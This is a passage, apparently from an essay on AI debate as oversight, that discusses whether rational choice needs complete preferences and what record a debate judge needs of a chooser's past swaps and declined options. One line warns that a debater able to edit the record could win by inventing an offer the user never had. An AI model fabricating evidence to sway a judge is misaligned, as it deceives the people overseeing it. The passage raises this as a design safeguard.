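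Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a strong reason to doubt the principle, and conclude that rationality doesn't require a complete ranking. The rule is well supported as long as a person can decline a swap, because keeping B is permissible anyway and the person loses nothing by following the rule. It needs an exception for forced choices. If B disappears and only A and C remain, both are worse than A+, and the person should obviously take A.

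### What separate debates would have to remember

A judge who hears only about B and A can't apply the rule, so someone has to tell the judge about the earlier swap. The question then becomes "May I swap B for A, having given up A+ for B?" If the rule is right, the answer is no, and Bob can defend that answer by pointing out that A+ is better than A, a comparison the judge can make.

The record would have to list the options a person turned down as well as the ones they chose. It needn't grow with every choice. If someone has turned down both A+ and A, the record can drop A, since anything worse than A is also worse than A+. It would also have to include the criterion the person was choosing by. Someone who turned down a tastier meal to save money can still choose a plainer one on price. Neither debater should be able to edit the record, or one could win by inventing an offer the user never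 had.

Each record should cover one chooser. If one user prefers B to A+ and another prefers A to B, neither has swapped A+ for A, so an adviser needn't keep its answers to different people consistent. It is harder to say whether a country counts as one chooser. One government may replace A+ with B, and the next, elected to change course, may want A. The rule would let the first government's choice restrict the second, which voters might resent. But if A+ is still available, no restriction is needed, because a debate can show the new government that it should bring back A+ rather than adopt A.
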